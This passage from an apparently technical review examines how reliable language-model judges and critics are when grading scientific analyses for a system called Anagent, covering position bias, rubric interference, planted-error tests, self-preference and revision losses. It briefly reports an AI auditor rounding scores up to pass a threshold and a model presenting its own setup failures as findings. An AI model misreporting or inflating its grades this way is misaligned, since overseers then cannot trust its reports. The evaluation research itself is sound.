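This may also explain part of the scale-reversal result. If the levels stay in numerical order while the anchors swap numbers, the best anchor moves from the end of the list to the beginning. A judge that tends to pick levels near the end of a list would then give different grades even if the numbers themselves had no effect on its choice.

Xu and colleagues also tested scales with two, three and nine levels. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 when a judge has no preference among positions and 1 when it always picks the same one. With three levels, V was between 0.025 and 0.066 for all six judges. It reached 0.172 with two levels and 0.220 with nine. The order of the levels is therefore a minor concern on a 0-to-2 scale like Anagent's.

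The order of the criteria had a larger effect. When a judge graded four or six criteria in one reply, a criterion's position significantly affected its average score in 58 of 60 tests. The gap between a criterion's best and worst positions was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-level scale (1 to 5). The largest gap was 0.80 points, a fifth of the scale's range. A fifth of Anagent's percentage scale is 20 points, more than the 13.47-point overall gain from building and training the full team.

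The order of the dimensions may affect Anagent's scores less, because its judge writes out its reasoning before grading, while Xu and colleagues told theirs to give only the scores. A fixed order also affects every system in a comparison, so much of the shift should cancel when researchers subtract one system's score from another's. It doesn't cancel when they compare dimensions, so part of the gap between a system's completeness and format scores could reflect where each dimension appears in the prompt.

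Telling the judge to ignore the order of the levels reduced the bias by only about 1 percent. Adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Xu and colleagues also shuffled the levels and averaged the scores over ten orders. Compared with ten gradings in one fixed order, this improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 cases, by up to 0.083. Shuffling the criteria helped in 6 of 12 cases. Averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from shuffling levels, while ten repeats of the same order gave only 8 percent of it. At temperature 0, repeated grading therefore helps little unless each repeat uses a different order.

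Labels can affect grades in other ways. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests changing the symbols for the levels, or the score that the prompt attaches to a reference answer. For the second test, the researchers had to generate lower-quality references, because the original ones all deserved a 5. Anagent's judge also receives a reference analysis, so a simple check would be to label it a 2 and see whether the judge's grades change.

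### Five grades in one reply

A language model can grade a criterion differently when the prompt includes other criteria. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference and tests for it by having a model grade each criterion alone and then together with the others. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues define criteria as mutually independent units. If that held in practice, a grade for accuracy would be the same whether or not the prompt also covered clarity.

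Two of its datasets resemble Anagent's task. FLASK has three fixed criteria with five levels each, and ResearchQA has scientific questions with up to eight criteria, each graded from 0 to 4. When the open model Qwen3-32B graded a criterion both alone and together with the others, the two grades matched 70 percent of the time on FLASK and 72 percent on ResearchQA. All three FLASK grades matched for only 41 percent of the answers. Noise can't explain the mismatches, because the models reproduced at least 98 percent of their grades when only the random seed changed.

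In one case, a model had filled in a blank about business ethics with a plausible but imprecise term. When the judge graded each criterion separately, it gave comprehension and factuality a 3 out of 5 each. When it graded them together with readability, it gave comprehension a 4 and factuality a 2. The total for those two criteria stayed the same, so an average would have hidden the change, but a critic's comments would have shown it because the judge's explanation for factuality became much harsher.

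Interference also grew with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA, the average shift for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. Anagent has five dimensions, midway between those two counts, and their overlapping definitions may increase the interference, although the paper doesn't test overlap separately.

Newer models still have this problem, but to a lesser degree. Rao and Callison-Burch compared grading one criterion per call with grading the whole rubric in one call, on texts that averaged nearly five criteria each. They also repeated the whole-rubric grading to see how much the grades varied without a change in method. The two methods disagreed more than the repeated gradings did, by 3.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 9.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They ran the separate gradings eight days before the joint ones, so changes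 to the models in between could explain some of this difference.

One form of spillover is the halo effect, in which a general impression of a text raises or lowers all of its grades. Researchers have documented it in human graders for a century. The effect is hard to measure because a good writer may deserve high grades for everything. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore removes the part of each essay's scores that its general quality explains, then checks whether the remaining scores for different traits are still correlated. For twelve language-model judges, the remaining correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

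Human graders show a halo effect too, but the study can't establish whether humans or models show more of it. The human graders' correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analyzed their scores alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they analyzed the same scores together with the models'. The researchers therefore warn against comparing halo figures from different studies.

Anagent's published averages can't rule out a halo effect. The judge scores completeness much lower than format on average, but it could still take a point off all five dimensions whenever an analysis is clumsy. If one general impression drives the five grades in each reply, the untrained team's thirty gains out of thirty are closer to six independent pieces of evidence.

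Grading one criterion per call prevents this kind of spillover. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, it cost only about 1.2 to 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric in one call.

Grading criteria separately is not necessarily more accurate, though. Rao and Callison-Burch reached the same main conclusions about their judges' accuracy with either method. The interference study used GPT-4.1 as an outside reference on HealthBench, the medical benchmark. Qwen3-8B agreed with it 73 percent of the time when grading criteria separately and 77 percent when grading them together. Qwen3-32B agreed with it 83 percent of the time when grading separately and 82 percent when grading together. A joint call therefore remains reasonable for Anagent's judge, with separate calls on a sample of analyses to see how much the grades change.

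As a remedy that keeps the single call, the interference study also trained models to make their joint grades match their own separate grades. On ResearchQA, Qwen3-8B's agreement between the two rose from 77 to 91 percent, and the share of answers with every grade matching rose from 22 to 59 percent. But the training did not make this model more accurate on HealthBench, where its joint grades' agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 77 to 73 percent.

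### Predicting grades from the rubric alone

A judge might also base its verdict mostly on how a criterion is worded, rather than on the text it is grading. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on HealthBench from the wording of each criterion, without showing it the answers being graded. Its balanced accuracy was 80 to 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

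This is less damning than it sounds, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Even a perfect judge would mark a criterion that requires an exact dose as unmet more often than one that requires a polite tone. Bagaria and colleagues recognized this and ran two further tests.

In one test, researchers reversed the meaning of criteria and kept the answers fixed. The judge's verdict changed in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers by Gemma and 32.2 percent for answers by Llama. Most of the time, the judge decided that the answer met neither version of the criterion. Some of those verdicts may be correct, since an answer that never mentions a drug satisfies neither "recommends the drug" nor "advises against the drug".

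The other test provides stronger evidence. The researchers kept the criterion fixed and generated one answer designed to meet it and another designed to violate it. The judge passed only the answer designed to meet the criterion in 37.7 percent of 493 pairs, and only the one designed to violate it in 17.8 percent. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce each of these outcomes 25 percent of the time. But the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, so the result is mainly a warning about using small models as graders.

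Anagent's five questions are the same for every analysis, so their wording can't be used to predict which analyses will score well. The equivalent risk is that the judge gives nearly every analysis the usual grade for each dimension. Researchers could check for this by having the judge grade an analysis of a different table against the original reference analysis. If completeness doesn't fall to 0, the judge's grades depend too little on the content.

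RULERS, the checklist method from Hong and colleagues, ties grades to the text by requiring the grader to quote evidence for its decisions. When the researchers removed this requirement, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, agreement with human scores fell on all four of their datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on weighted kappa. Each drop is small enough to be chance, so the effect on accuracy is uncertain. Quotations are more clearly useful for checking grades, because a person who doubts a grade can look at the quoted passage instead of rereading the whole text.

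For Anagent, quotations would work best for accuracy and faithfulness, since the grader could quote a claim from the analysis and the table cell that supports or contradicts it. Completeness is harder to support with quotations because a missing finding leaves nothing to quote. The grader could quote the passage for each finding it counts as present, and a person would then need to look only for the remaining findings.

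## Scientific errors the grader misses and texts it favours

A grader that correctly ignores the rubric's order and numbering could still give a false analysis a score of 2. To test for this, researchers keep the rubric fixed and vary the analysis, either by damaging its content or by comparing texts by different writers.

### Planting an error

In a planted-error test, a researcher takes a good analysis, introduces one error and checks whether the relevant grade falls. Software engineers have long checked their tests this way, by putting small faults into a working program and counting how many the tests catch. *RubricCraft* (2026) compares rubrics to software tests and cites work from 2014 in which catching planted faults correlated with catching real ones. That correlation may not hold for graders of scientific prose.

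Here are some errors that a researcher could plant in analyses of the laser table and the two game-theory tables:

| Planted error | Grade that should fall | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number: a peak current of 1,120 A instead of 112 A | Accuracy | The table |
| Trend: the Shapley value leaves more cases unfinished than the Banzhaf value in the second table | Accuracy | The table |
| Cause: the laser's emission starts from shot noise | Faithfulness | The paper, or the table and the right formula |
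| Citation: a real paper that doesn't contain the claim | Faithfulness | The cited paper |
| Contradiction: 3 THz in one sentence and 0.3 THz in the next | Clarity and accuracy | The text for clarity, the table for accuracy |

The original analysis must deserve a 2 on the dimension being tested, because under Anagent's anchors an analysis that is already "partially accurate" can take on another error and rightly stay at 1. Grades on the unaffected dimensions should not change. If the clarity grade falls because one digit changed, the grader has detected something, but a critic's comments might lead the writer to revise the prose instead of the digit.

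The test also needs harmless edits of about the same size, such as changing "112 A" to "112 amperes", because some grades drop from noise alone. If the accuracy grade drops after 70 percent of the planted errors and 14 percent of the harmless edits, the grader is catching fewer than 70 percent of the errors.

Some errors planted to test graders are not real errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), a language model planted faulty equations, false claims, broken arguments and flawed experimental designs in clean papers. The researchers checked 40 of these by hand and found 33 real errors, five ambiguous cases and two that weren't errors. A perfect reviewer might therefore flag only 82.5 percent of that sample. The doubtful cases were mostly changed numbers and empirical claims, which are also the most useful kinds for testing a grader of tables.

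*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test that uses three damaged versions of each of 115 papers. One has a conclusion that no longer fits its result, one exaggerates a finding, and one has a result that contradicts the conclusion. The exaggerated findings resemble Anagent's game-theory answer, which turned a gap of 0.04 percentage points into a claim about computing resources. The systems under test write free-text reviews, so another model, GPT-5.4 nano, decides whether any criticism identifies the planted error. It may wrongly give credit when a review criticizes the right claim for the wrong reason. A rubric grader can also lower a grade for the wrong reason, so its explanation is worth reading too.

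### Basketball news in an oceanography answer

D'Souza and colleagues tested the graders in YESciEval by damaging answers to scientific questions. Four open models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Mistral Large) answered 348 questions from 33 research fields, using five abstracts per question, and 73 biomedical questions, using up to 40 abstracts per question. The same four models then graded the original and damaged answers from 1 to 5 on each of the nine criteria.

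| Criterion | Subtle damage | Extreme damage |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, relevancy, informativeness, coherence | Add a sentence from another answer in the same field | Add a sentence of sports news |
| Completeness | Remove the last sentence | Remove it and add sports news |
| Integration | Remove the first connecting word | Remove all connecting words |
| Cohesion | Swap the last two sentences | Shuffle all sentences |
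| Readability | Add a snippet from a casual blog | Add a tweet |
| Conciseness | Restate the last sentence | Restate every sentence |

Llama 3.1 8B, without special training, gave an average correctness score of more than 4 out of 5 to answers with added irrelevant sentences. For example, one answer about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific Ocean had an added sentence about the US basketball team beating France to win Olympic gold.

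Training the grader on grades of undamaged answers made it even more lenient. Reinforcement learning on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. After reinforcement learning on a mixture, it scored extremely damaged answers at about 1 and subtly damaged ones at about 3, while its scores for undamaged answers stayed fairly high.

These scores are weak evidence that training fixes the problem, because the researchers had trained the model to give exactly these scores: 1 for extreme damage and 3 or less for subtle damage. The test answers contained the same kinds of damage as the training answers, and the sports news came from a single article, so the model may have learned to recognise text about basketball rather than bad science. Şahinuç and colleagues provide better evidence that training helps. They trained small graders on related-work sections and peer reviews, and these graders also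 beat comparable models on kinds of scientific writing that weren't in their training data.

The damage YESciEval does to texts also differs from the errors a scientist would worry about, because none of it alters a number, reverses a trend or changes a cause. YESciEval uses the same damage to test four criteria, so it can't show whether a grader lowered the right score. In the Pacific example, the last sentence states only that the studies improve understanding of nitrogen fixation, so a grader would be right to leave the completeness score unchanged when that sentence is removed.

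D'Souza and colleagues also checked Llama 8B's comments on 30 questions by hand. The comments often mentioned that minor details were missing but did not name them. This is tolerable when the model is only used as a judge, but a writer revising from a critic's comments needs to know what to add.

### Errors in the text and errors in the source

A grader can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences. Genovese and colleagues describe a study by Brake and Schaaf in which Llama-2-70B, an older model, looked for contradictions within clinical notes. Its agreement with human reviewers was perfect for the patient's gender (kappa 1.00), high for age (0.79) and much lower for body parts (0.32).

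To catch most factual errors, the grader also needs the source. Genovese and colleagues describe VeriFact, a system that looks up facts in a patient's record and checks each statement in a hospital summary against them. It agreed with clinicians on 92.7 percent of sentences and performed better when it retrieved more facts. But it often marked statements in clinicians' own summaries as unsupported, because the clinicians had included details missing from the record. A grader that has only the table could likewise mark statements in AnaBench's reference analyses as unsupported, because their writers also knew more than the table contains.

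A grader that relies on a writer's account of its work instead of the source can miss errors. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test with eight types of error planted in the actions of AI agents that use electronic health records, with each faulty run paired with a correct one. Judges needed the record system's responses to detect errors that the final answer could hide, and reading the agent's reasoning added little. Medical models were not necessarily better judges than general ones.

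This supports giving Anagent's judge the table or figure as well as the reference analysis.

Some errors also take a calculation to detect. Suppose a writer claims that each electron bunch lasts at least 180 picoseconds, ten times the correct minimum. The table doesn't list a duration, so the grader has to divide the charge by the peak current. Anagent's expert can run Python for this, but its critic gets a single turn and has to do the arithmetic itself.

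An analysis can report its results accurately and still draw a false conclusion from them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran for Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader that compared the report with the results would find the numbers correct, and would have to examine the experiment's setup to catch the mistake.

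Judges also miss errors that they have enough information to catch. In Peng and colleagues' study of research reports and code, the most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, wrongly accepted that a report kept to the years 2019 to 2023. GPT-5.4 had to check whether a programmer had merged similar tests. It found some merged tests, overlooked the repetitive ones that remained, and passed the code. A judge grading a table could similarly check three correct values and miss an error in the fourth.

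None of these experiments planted errors in the analysis of a plot. Detection rates could well be lower there, because the grader also has to read values off the axes.

### A correct comment with the wrong grade

A grader can find an error and still not lower the score enough. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checked 23 research packages written for other AI agents to read. For one type of planted error, the auditor flagged 22 of 23 cases as critical but didn't lower the score for the relevant dimension as far as the rubric required. In 17 packages, it also rounded its overall average up just enough to reach the acceptance threshold.

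The paper recommends that language models list their findings and that a program calculate the verdict. A program already averages Anagent's five grades, but the model chooses each grade. Guo and colleagues could have the model list every wrong value and have a program lower the accuracy grade accordingly. The score would then reflect the errors in the grader's own explanation, though not the errors the grader misses.

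A critic's comments matter more than the grade it gives, so a test that counts only drops in grade could make a useful critic look worse than it is.

### Model-written replies and clinicians' replies

Graders may also favor certain writers. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) collected 157 questions from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic and the care team's replies. A bot based on GPT-4 answered the same questions. Three clinicians graded all 314 replies without knowing who wrote them, and senior colleagues settled large disagreements.

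The clinicians rated the care team higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot higher only for empathy. Four language models used the same rubric, and Hao and colleagues report that all four favored the bot on every criterion. These are the average totals, out of 20, for three of them:

| Grader | Bot | Care team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.70 | 15.83 | 1.87 |
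| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.05 | 13.14 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 | 15.50 | 13.57 | 1.93 |

The fourth grader was GPT-4, the model behind the bot, and its result is unclear. The main text says it preferred the bot, but a figure caption gives the care team the higher average, 19.45 to 17.7.

Gemini and Llama favored the bot by as much as GPT-4o did, which suggests a general preference for model-written prose. Hao and colleagues instead suspect that models recognize text from their own architecture. Length probably doesn't explain the preference, since the bot's replies averaged 135 words and the care team's 132. The care team's replies also scored better on standard readability formulas. However, the clinicians worked in the same specialty at the same clinic as the care team, so they may have favored its usual way of answering. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

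Genovese and colleagues report a similar result from G-Eval, in which GPT-4 scored summaries by GPT-3.5 above human-written ones even when people preferred the human versions. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI's Hong (2026) found that newer models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a direct concern for a system like Anagent, in which the same model can be both writer and critic.

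People sometimes prefer model-written text too, which can make a biased judge look accurate. In one set of long answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote each answer matched the human labels 68.1 percent of the time. None of their judges did significantly better, even though they were given the full answers.

### Self-preference under a rubric

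A judge that gives its own work high grades isn't necessarily biased. Its work may be good, or it may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, allowed for both by looking only at criteria that a text had failed:

self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that a judge passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

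Twelve models wrote texts and judged one another's work with yes-or-no criteria. Each judge had a self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. In one benchmark, the criteria were instructions such as "no commas", which a program could check exactly. Even there, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, although the result was statistically significant for only two.

The ratios were much larger when the models judged code without running it: 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120B and 20.15 for GPT-5. GPT-5's ratio overstates the problem, because its verdicts on code were right 97 percent of the time. It rarely passed other models' failures, and dividing by a small number gives a large ratio. A strong programmer's mistakes are also harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, gpt-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.13 in the hardest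 group, but GPT-5's was still 13.74.

A model that misunderstands a problem while writing may misunderstand it again while grading. If so, telling it to be impartial wouldn't help. In Anagent, a model that misreads a plot when writing could misread it the same way when acting as critic, and would then find nothing to correct.

The results were more mixed on HealthBench, the medical benchmark, where many criteria are subjective. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. But five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, meaning they passed their own failures less often than those of unrelated models. A majority vote of five models determined the correct verdicts here, so these figures are less certain than the ones for code.

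D'Souza and colleagues found no self-preference in YESciEval, where all four graders gave Qwen's answers the highest average score. Their test could have missed it, though, because a grader can rank Qwen first and still overrate its own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own work and could be more so.

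Pombal and colleagues found that judges using itemized rubrics showed much less self-preference than judges picking the better of two texts, but about as much as judges giving one overall score. Grading one criterion at a time was slightly worse than grading all of them together. Criteria about communication produced more bias than criteria about accuracy, so Anagent's clarity grade is probably more prone to it than its accuracy grade. Removing criteria on which the judges often disagreed reduced the bias.

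### Length, dense tables and confident wording

*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classifies the mistakes that judges make on long research reports. Judging reports on qualities outside the rubric accounted for 63.5 percent of them, so putting a rubric in the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow it. Only 7.7 percent came from treating length, organization or formatting as a sign of good content. Judges also rewarded dense tables and numbers while overlooking whether the data were correct or traceable.

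Length may still matter in combination with other biases. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference correlated with the length of a model's output, though they didn't show that length caused it. Anagent's rubric has no dimension for wordiness, so a padded analysis can gain completeness points for extra findings and lose points only if the grader lowers its clarity score. YESciEval's conciseness test could be adapted to check this by restating every sentence of an analysis and seeing whether any grade rises.

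A researcher could test tone similarly by replacing "may" with "clearly" throughout a sound analysis of the laser table and adding the phrase "synergistic balance". The facts about the machine would be the same, so the accuracy score should not rise, and the faithfulness score should fall if the table doesn't justify the added certainty. None of these studies changed tone alone, so the evidence that confident wording sways graders is weaker than the evidence that they favour model-written text.

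Comparing texts side by side has an advantage over scoring them one at a time, which in *DeepResearch RewardBench* often produced ties or put the worse report first, even when the reports clearly differed in quality. But Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference in side-by-side comparisons. A sensible compromise is to compare texts side by side only when the judge comes from a different model family than either writer.

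### Panels whose mistakes coincide

Having several graders vote should cancel some individual errors. If three graders are each right 80 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80 percent of the time, despite using three times the compute of a single grader.

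Genovese and colleagues describe an early study by Verga and colleagues in which a panel of smaller models from different families agreed with people better than GPT-4 did (kappa of 0.906 versus 0.841 on one set of trivia questions). But Genovese and colleagues also describe a study of clinical summaries in which the best single judges were more reliable than panels. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five models reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Including accurate judges helped most, and different model families helped somewhat less.

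Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often graders make the same mistakes. They compared language-model judges with Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each allowed answer and writes no explanation. Despite Jev's different design, when it was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if their errors were independent.

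Suppose two of those language models join Jev in a panel of three. Both would have to disagree with Jev to overturn one of its confident errors. That would happen about a quarter of the time if errors were independent, but in roughly 4 percent of cases at most at the observed rate.

A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, showed a similar but weaker pattern, with figures of 86.5 and 47.9 percent. More expensive language models also made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tried having a decision model pass only its uncertain cases to a language model. This saved money, but accuracy was never more than 2.7 points above that of the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cutoff.

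An "error" in that study is a departure from the human label, and some labels may reflect grading habits that the rubric didn't mention. Such habits could explain why Jev and the language models graded more harshly than people on six of the seven sets with graded scales. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of the rubric.

Planted errors avoid this ambiguity because the researcher knows what is wrong. If one grader misses 30 of 100 planted errors, an independent second grader with the same detection rate should catch about 21 of those 30. If it catches only five, it adds little. A different kind of check may add more, such as a program that compares every number in an analysis with the table. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* also recommends combining model judges with rule-based checks.

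### Errors that human reviewers missed

People also miss errors. In another study that Genovese and colleagues describe, GPT-4o graded answers to medical questions in 94 test cases. It caught some clinical errors that human reviewers had missed, such as an answer about asthma medication that included drugs that don't treat asthma. Model assistance also cut evaluation time from about six hours to 35 minutes. The study compared the model with a single reviewer, so a second clinician might have caught the same mistakes.

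Catches like these make some agreement figures misleading. If an expert passes a false claim and the grader flags it, the usual comparison counts the grader as wrong. In Collaco and colleagues' study of surgical patients' messages, the judge rejected 50 replies that the physicians accepted. Most of those rejections may have been the judge's mistakes, but kappa doesn't separate false alarms from errors that the physicians overlooked.

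Planted errors allow a fairer comparison because experts can take the same test. A grader that catches 60 percent of them does well if experts catch 50 percent, and it is especially useful if it catches errors the experts miss. For real analyses, a third person can settle disagreements by checking the source. With the laser table, checking a disputed current takes a few seconds, but checking a disputed cause takes considerably longer.

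## What happens when the writer revises

A judge that wrongly marks a correct claim as false lowers a score, but a critic that makes the same mistake may lead the writer to delete the claim. To tell whether a critic helps, researchers have to count both the errors the writer fixes after reading the comments and the correct passages the writer damages.

Anagent's loop allows at most one revision, and the last draft is the output. The critic never sees the revised draft, so nothing in the run checks whether the writer followed the comments or damaged a good passage. Guo and colleagues describe no rule for stopping early when the first draft receives five 2s, or for going back to the first draft when the second is worse.

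Two details of the design could make revision more likely to damage a draft. The critic's prompt asks for comments on all five dimensions, so a draft that is already clear still gets a comment on clarity. And the formula for the writer's second turn lists the task, the retrieved facts and the feedback as inputs, but not the first draft. The software may still supply the draft as part of the conversation so far. If it doesn't, the writer has to start over using feedback on a text it can't see, and will keep a good sentence only if it happens to write it again.

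### Evidence on Anagent's critic

Guo and colleagues ran the team with and without its critic. Without special training, adding the critic could lower small models' results, which Guo and colleagues attribute to those models' limited ability to reflect, while more capable models responded differently. After training, the critic improved results. The paper's text gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

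Both findings are harder to interpret because the comparison uses the text-similarity score. If a critic's comment led the writer to add a true observation missing from the authors' own paragraph, that score would fall. The training also changed both the writer and the critic, so the trained writer may simply be better at using comments. Pairing the trained writer with the untrained critic, and the untrained writer with the trained critic, would separate the effects of training each one.

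The whole team's gains don't show whether the critic helped, either. The untrained Qwen3-VL-4B team scored about two points higher than the single model on text similarity, but the planner and expert could have produced that gain even if the critic lowered the score.

In another experiment, one model critiqued and revised its own analysis, following Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine method. Guo and colleagues report ten rounds and ten model calls, so each call presumably combined a critique with a rewrite. The text-similarity score rose from 26.76 to 26.79 percent, while the process used about 40 times as many tokens as a single draft.

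The score could hardly have moved, so that result doesn't prove self-critique is useless. Guo and colleagues also had the model write ten separate drafts of each analysis and kept the one with the highest text-similarity score. This method has an unfair advantage because it requires the reference analysis, yet it still reached only 27.03. If the scores of ten drafts follow a bell curve, the best should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. A gain of 0.27 points therefore implies that the scores for drafts of the same analysis typically differed by less than 0.2 points. Either the drafts were nearly identical or the scoring formulas barely distinguish them. Scores vary far more between tasks. Among the Anagent outputs that Guo and colleagues print, the game-theory answer scored 11.28 percent and the topology answer 72.41 percent. A revision could correct a wrong number in a long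 paragraph and leave this score almost unchanged.

A stronger model did help in a third experiment. GPT-4.1-mini served as planner, expert and critic for four writers, and scores rose by at least 10.68 percent in relative terms. Because three roles changed at once, the critic's share of the gain is unknown. An experiment that changed only the critic would measure it, ideally with a control group in which the writer revises without comments.

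### A simple model of gains and losses

A revision can change a draft's quality in two directions. Treat the draft as a set of statements, each right or wrong, and count a missing finding as a wrong one. Then

net change = (share wrong × chance flagged × chance fixed) − (share right × chance wrongly flagged × chance broken)

Suppose the critic flags half of the wrong statements and a fifth of the right ones. The writer fixes half of the wrong statements that the critic flags, and breaks 40 percent of the right ones. These numbers are made up for illustration. The results depend heavily on how good the first draft is:

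| Right in the first draft | Fixed (points) | Broken (points) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | 4.0 | +8.5 |
| 80% | 5.0 | 6.4 | −1.4 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7.2 | −4.7 |

A critic and writer that improve a poor draft make a good one worse, with the break-even point at about 76 percent. A good draft has few errors to fix and many correct statements that revision could make wrong, so even a modest rate of false alarms introduces more errors than the revision fixes.

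Whether a critic improves more by catching more errors or by raising fewer false alarms therefore depends on the quality of the draft. For the draft that is 80 percent right, raising the share of errors flagged from 50 to 70 percent turns the loss of 1.4 points into a gain of 0.6, while halving the false alarms turns it into a gain of 1.8. For the draft that is 50 percent right, catching more errors helps more than reducing false alarms. A critic should flag possible errors more readily for a weak writer than for a strong one.

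By this reasoning, the small models in Anagent should have been easy to help, because their first drafts were weak. If a critic makes a half-right draft worse, it must be more likely to break a correct statement than to fix a wrong one. Guo and colleagues report a drop in text similarity, which may not reflect a loss of quality. If it does, those critics were worse than the hypothetical critic above.

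The model gives a misplaced comma the same weight as a reversed conclusion. It also assumes that the writer changes only what the critic flagged, but a writer that regenerates the whole paragraph can introduce errors into sentences the critic didn't flag.

### Counting the answers that revision breaks

Puzzles with checkable answers allow a direct test, since a researcher can count both kinds of change. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, had four models from 2024 and early 2025 answer a set of problems and revise once. One set was the Game of 24, in which the player has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The published percentages correspond to 98 puzzles. After one round of Self-Refine, the results for two of the models were:

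| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right before revision | 17 | 83 |
| Wrong answers fixed | 27 of 81 (33%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Right answers broken | 11 of 17 (65%) | 37 of 83 (45%) |
| Right after revision | 33 | 51 |

Both models fixed exactly a third of their wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 was less likely to break a right one. Yet after revising, GPT-4o had 16 more puzzles right and DeepSeek-R1 had 32 fewer, because DeepSeek-R1 started with far more right answers. The fix rates are equal partly by luck, since the puzzles that a strong model gets wrong are probably harder, but the pattern is what the simple model predicts.

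Wan and colleagues also had the models revise without detailed written feedback, a control that Anagent lacked. Feedback helped GPT-4o, which corrected its answers to 27 puzzles with it and 11 without it, and made about the same number of correct answers wrong either way. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers in both cases, but made 37 correct answers wrong with feedback and 25 without it. It had little to criticize, and its feedback apparently led it to abandon correct answers.

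Across all five problem sets and four models, one round of Self-Refine raised accuracy in six cases, lowered it in eleven and left it unchanged in three. Some of these differences amount to one or two problems out of 30. A version of TICK, the checklist method, produced the most extreme result. OpenAI's o3-mini initially solved 85 of the 98 Game of 24 puzzles, but none after revising with the checklist. A score of exactly zero suggests that the scoring program rejected the format of the revised answers, rather than that the model became unable to do the arithmetic. Either failure would ruin the output of an automated loop.

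Unlike a puzzle solution, a scientific analysis can improve in one respect and get worse in another in a single revision. For example, a writer might add the missing comparison between the electron bunch and the laser wavelength, but replace the correct cause of the emission with shot noise because the critic had learned the usual textbook explanation. The revision would earn a higher completeness grade but mislead readers about the physics.

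### Damage that a right answer hides

A revision can also break the reasoning without changing the conclusion. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a method in which a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem, critiques and corrects each one four times, and takes a majority vote. In the problem, triangle ABC has equal sides AB and BC. A figure shows an angle of 124 degrees, and the answer is 28.

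The first version of one solution correctly puts the 124-degree angle of an isosceles triangle at B, where the equal sides meet, and makes the angles at A and C equal. In the second round, the writer adds a faulty argument about exterior angles. The critic objects, but describes a different mistake and proposes the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make x negative. The writer ignores the equation and rebuilds the proof with 124 degrees at A and equal angles at B and C. No such triangle exists, because the equal sides would require a second 124-degree angle at C.

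Bilal and colleagues present this solution as an example of the main way their method succeeds, and they call the rebuilt proof valid. The answer was 28 throughout, so a program that checks only answers would find nothing wrong. Readers of a scientific analysis mostly want the reasoning, and a grader that checks only the conclusion would miss this kind of harm. Another of the eight solutions was right after the second and third rounds but wrong after the fourth, and the critic missed the change.

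Bilal and colleagues express the change in accuracy at each round as recoveries minus regressions, which is the simple model without separate terms for flagging and fixing. For some models, some rounds of correction lowered the accuracy of individual solutions. The method still improved the final results, because a wrong answer introduced in one solution rarely wins a vote among eight. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with a plain vote and 58.0 percent with refinement before the vote. The full method makes 104 model calls per problem, compared with eight for the plain vote, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

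Voting across drafts works directly on numbers, but prose must first be broken into claims. A program could collect the claims from several revised drafts and flag any that appears in only one. Some flagged claims would be errors and some would be the best observations in the set, so they should be checked against the table, not automatically deleted.

### Who decides that an answer improved

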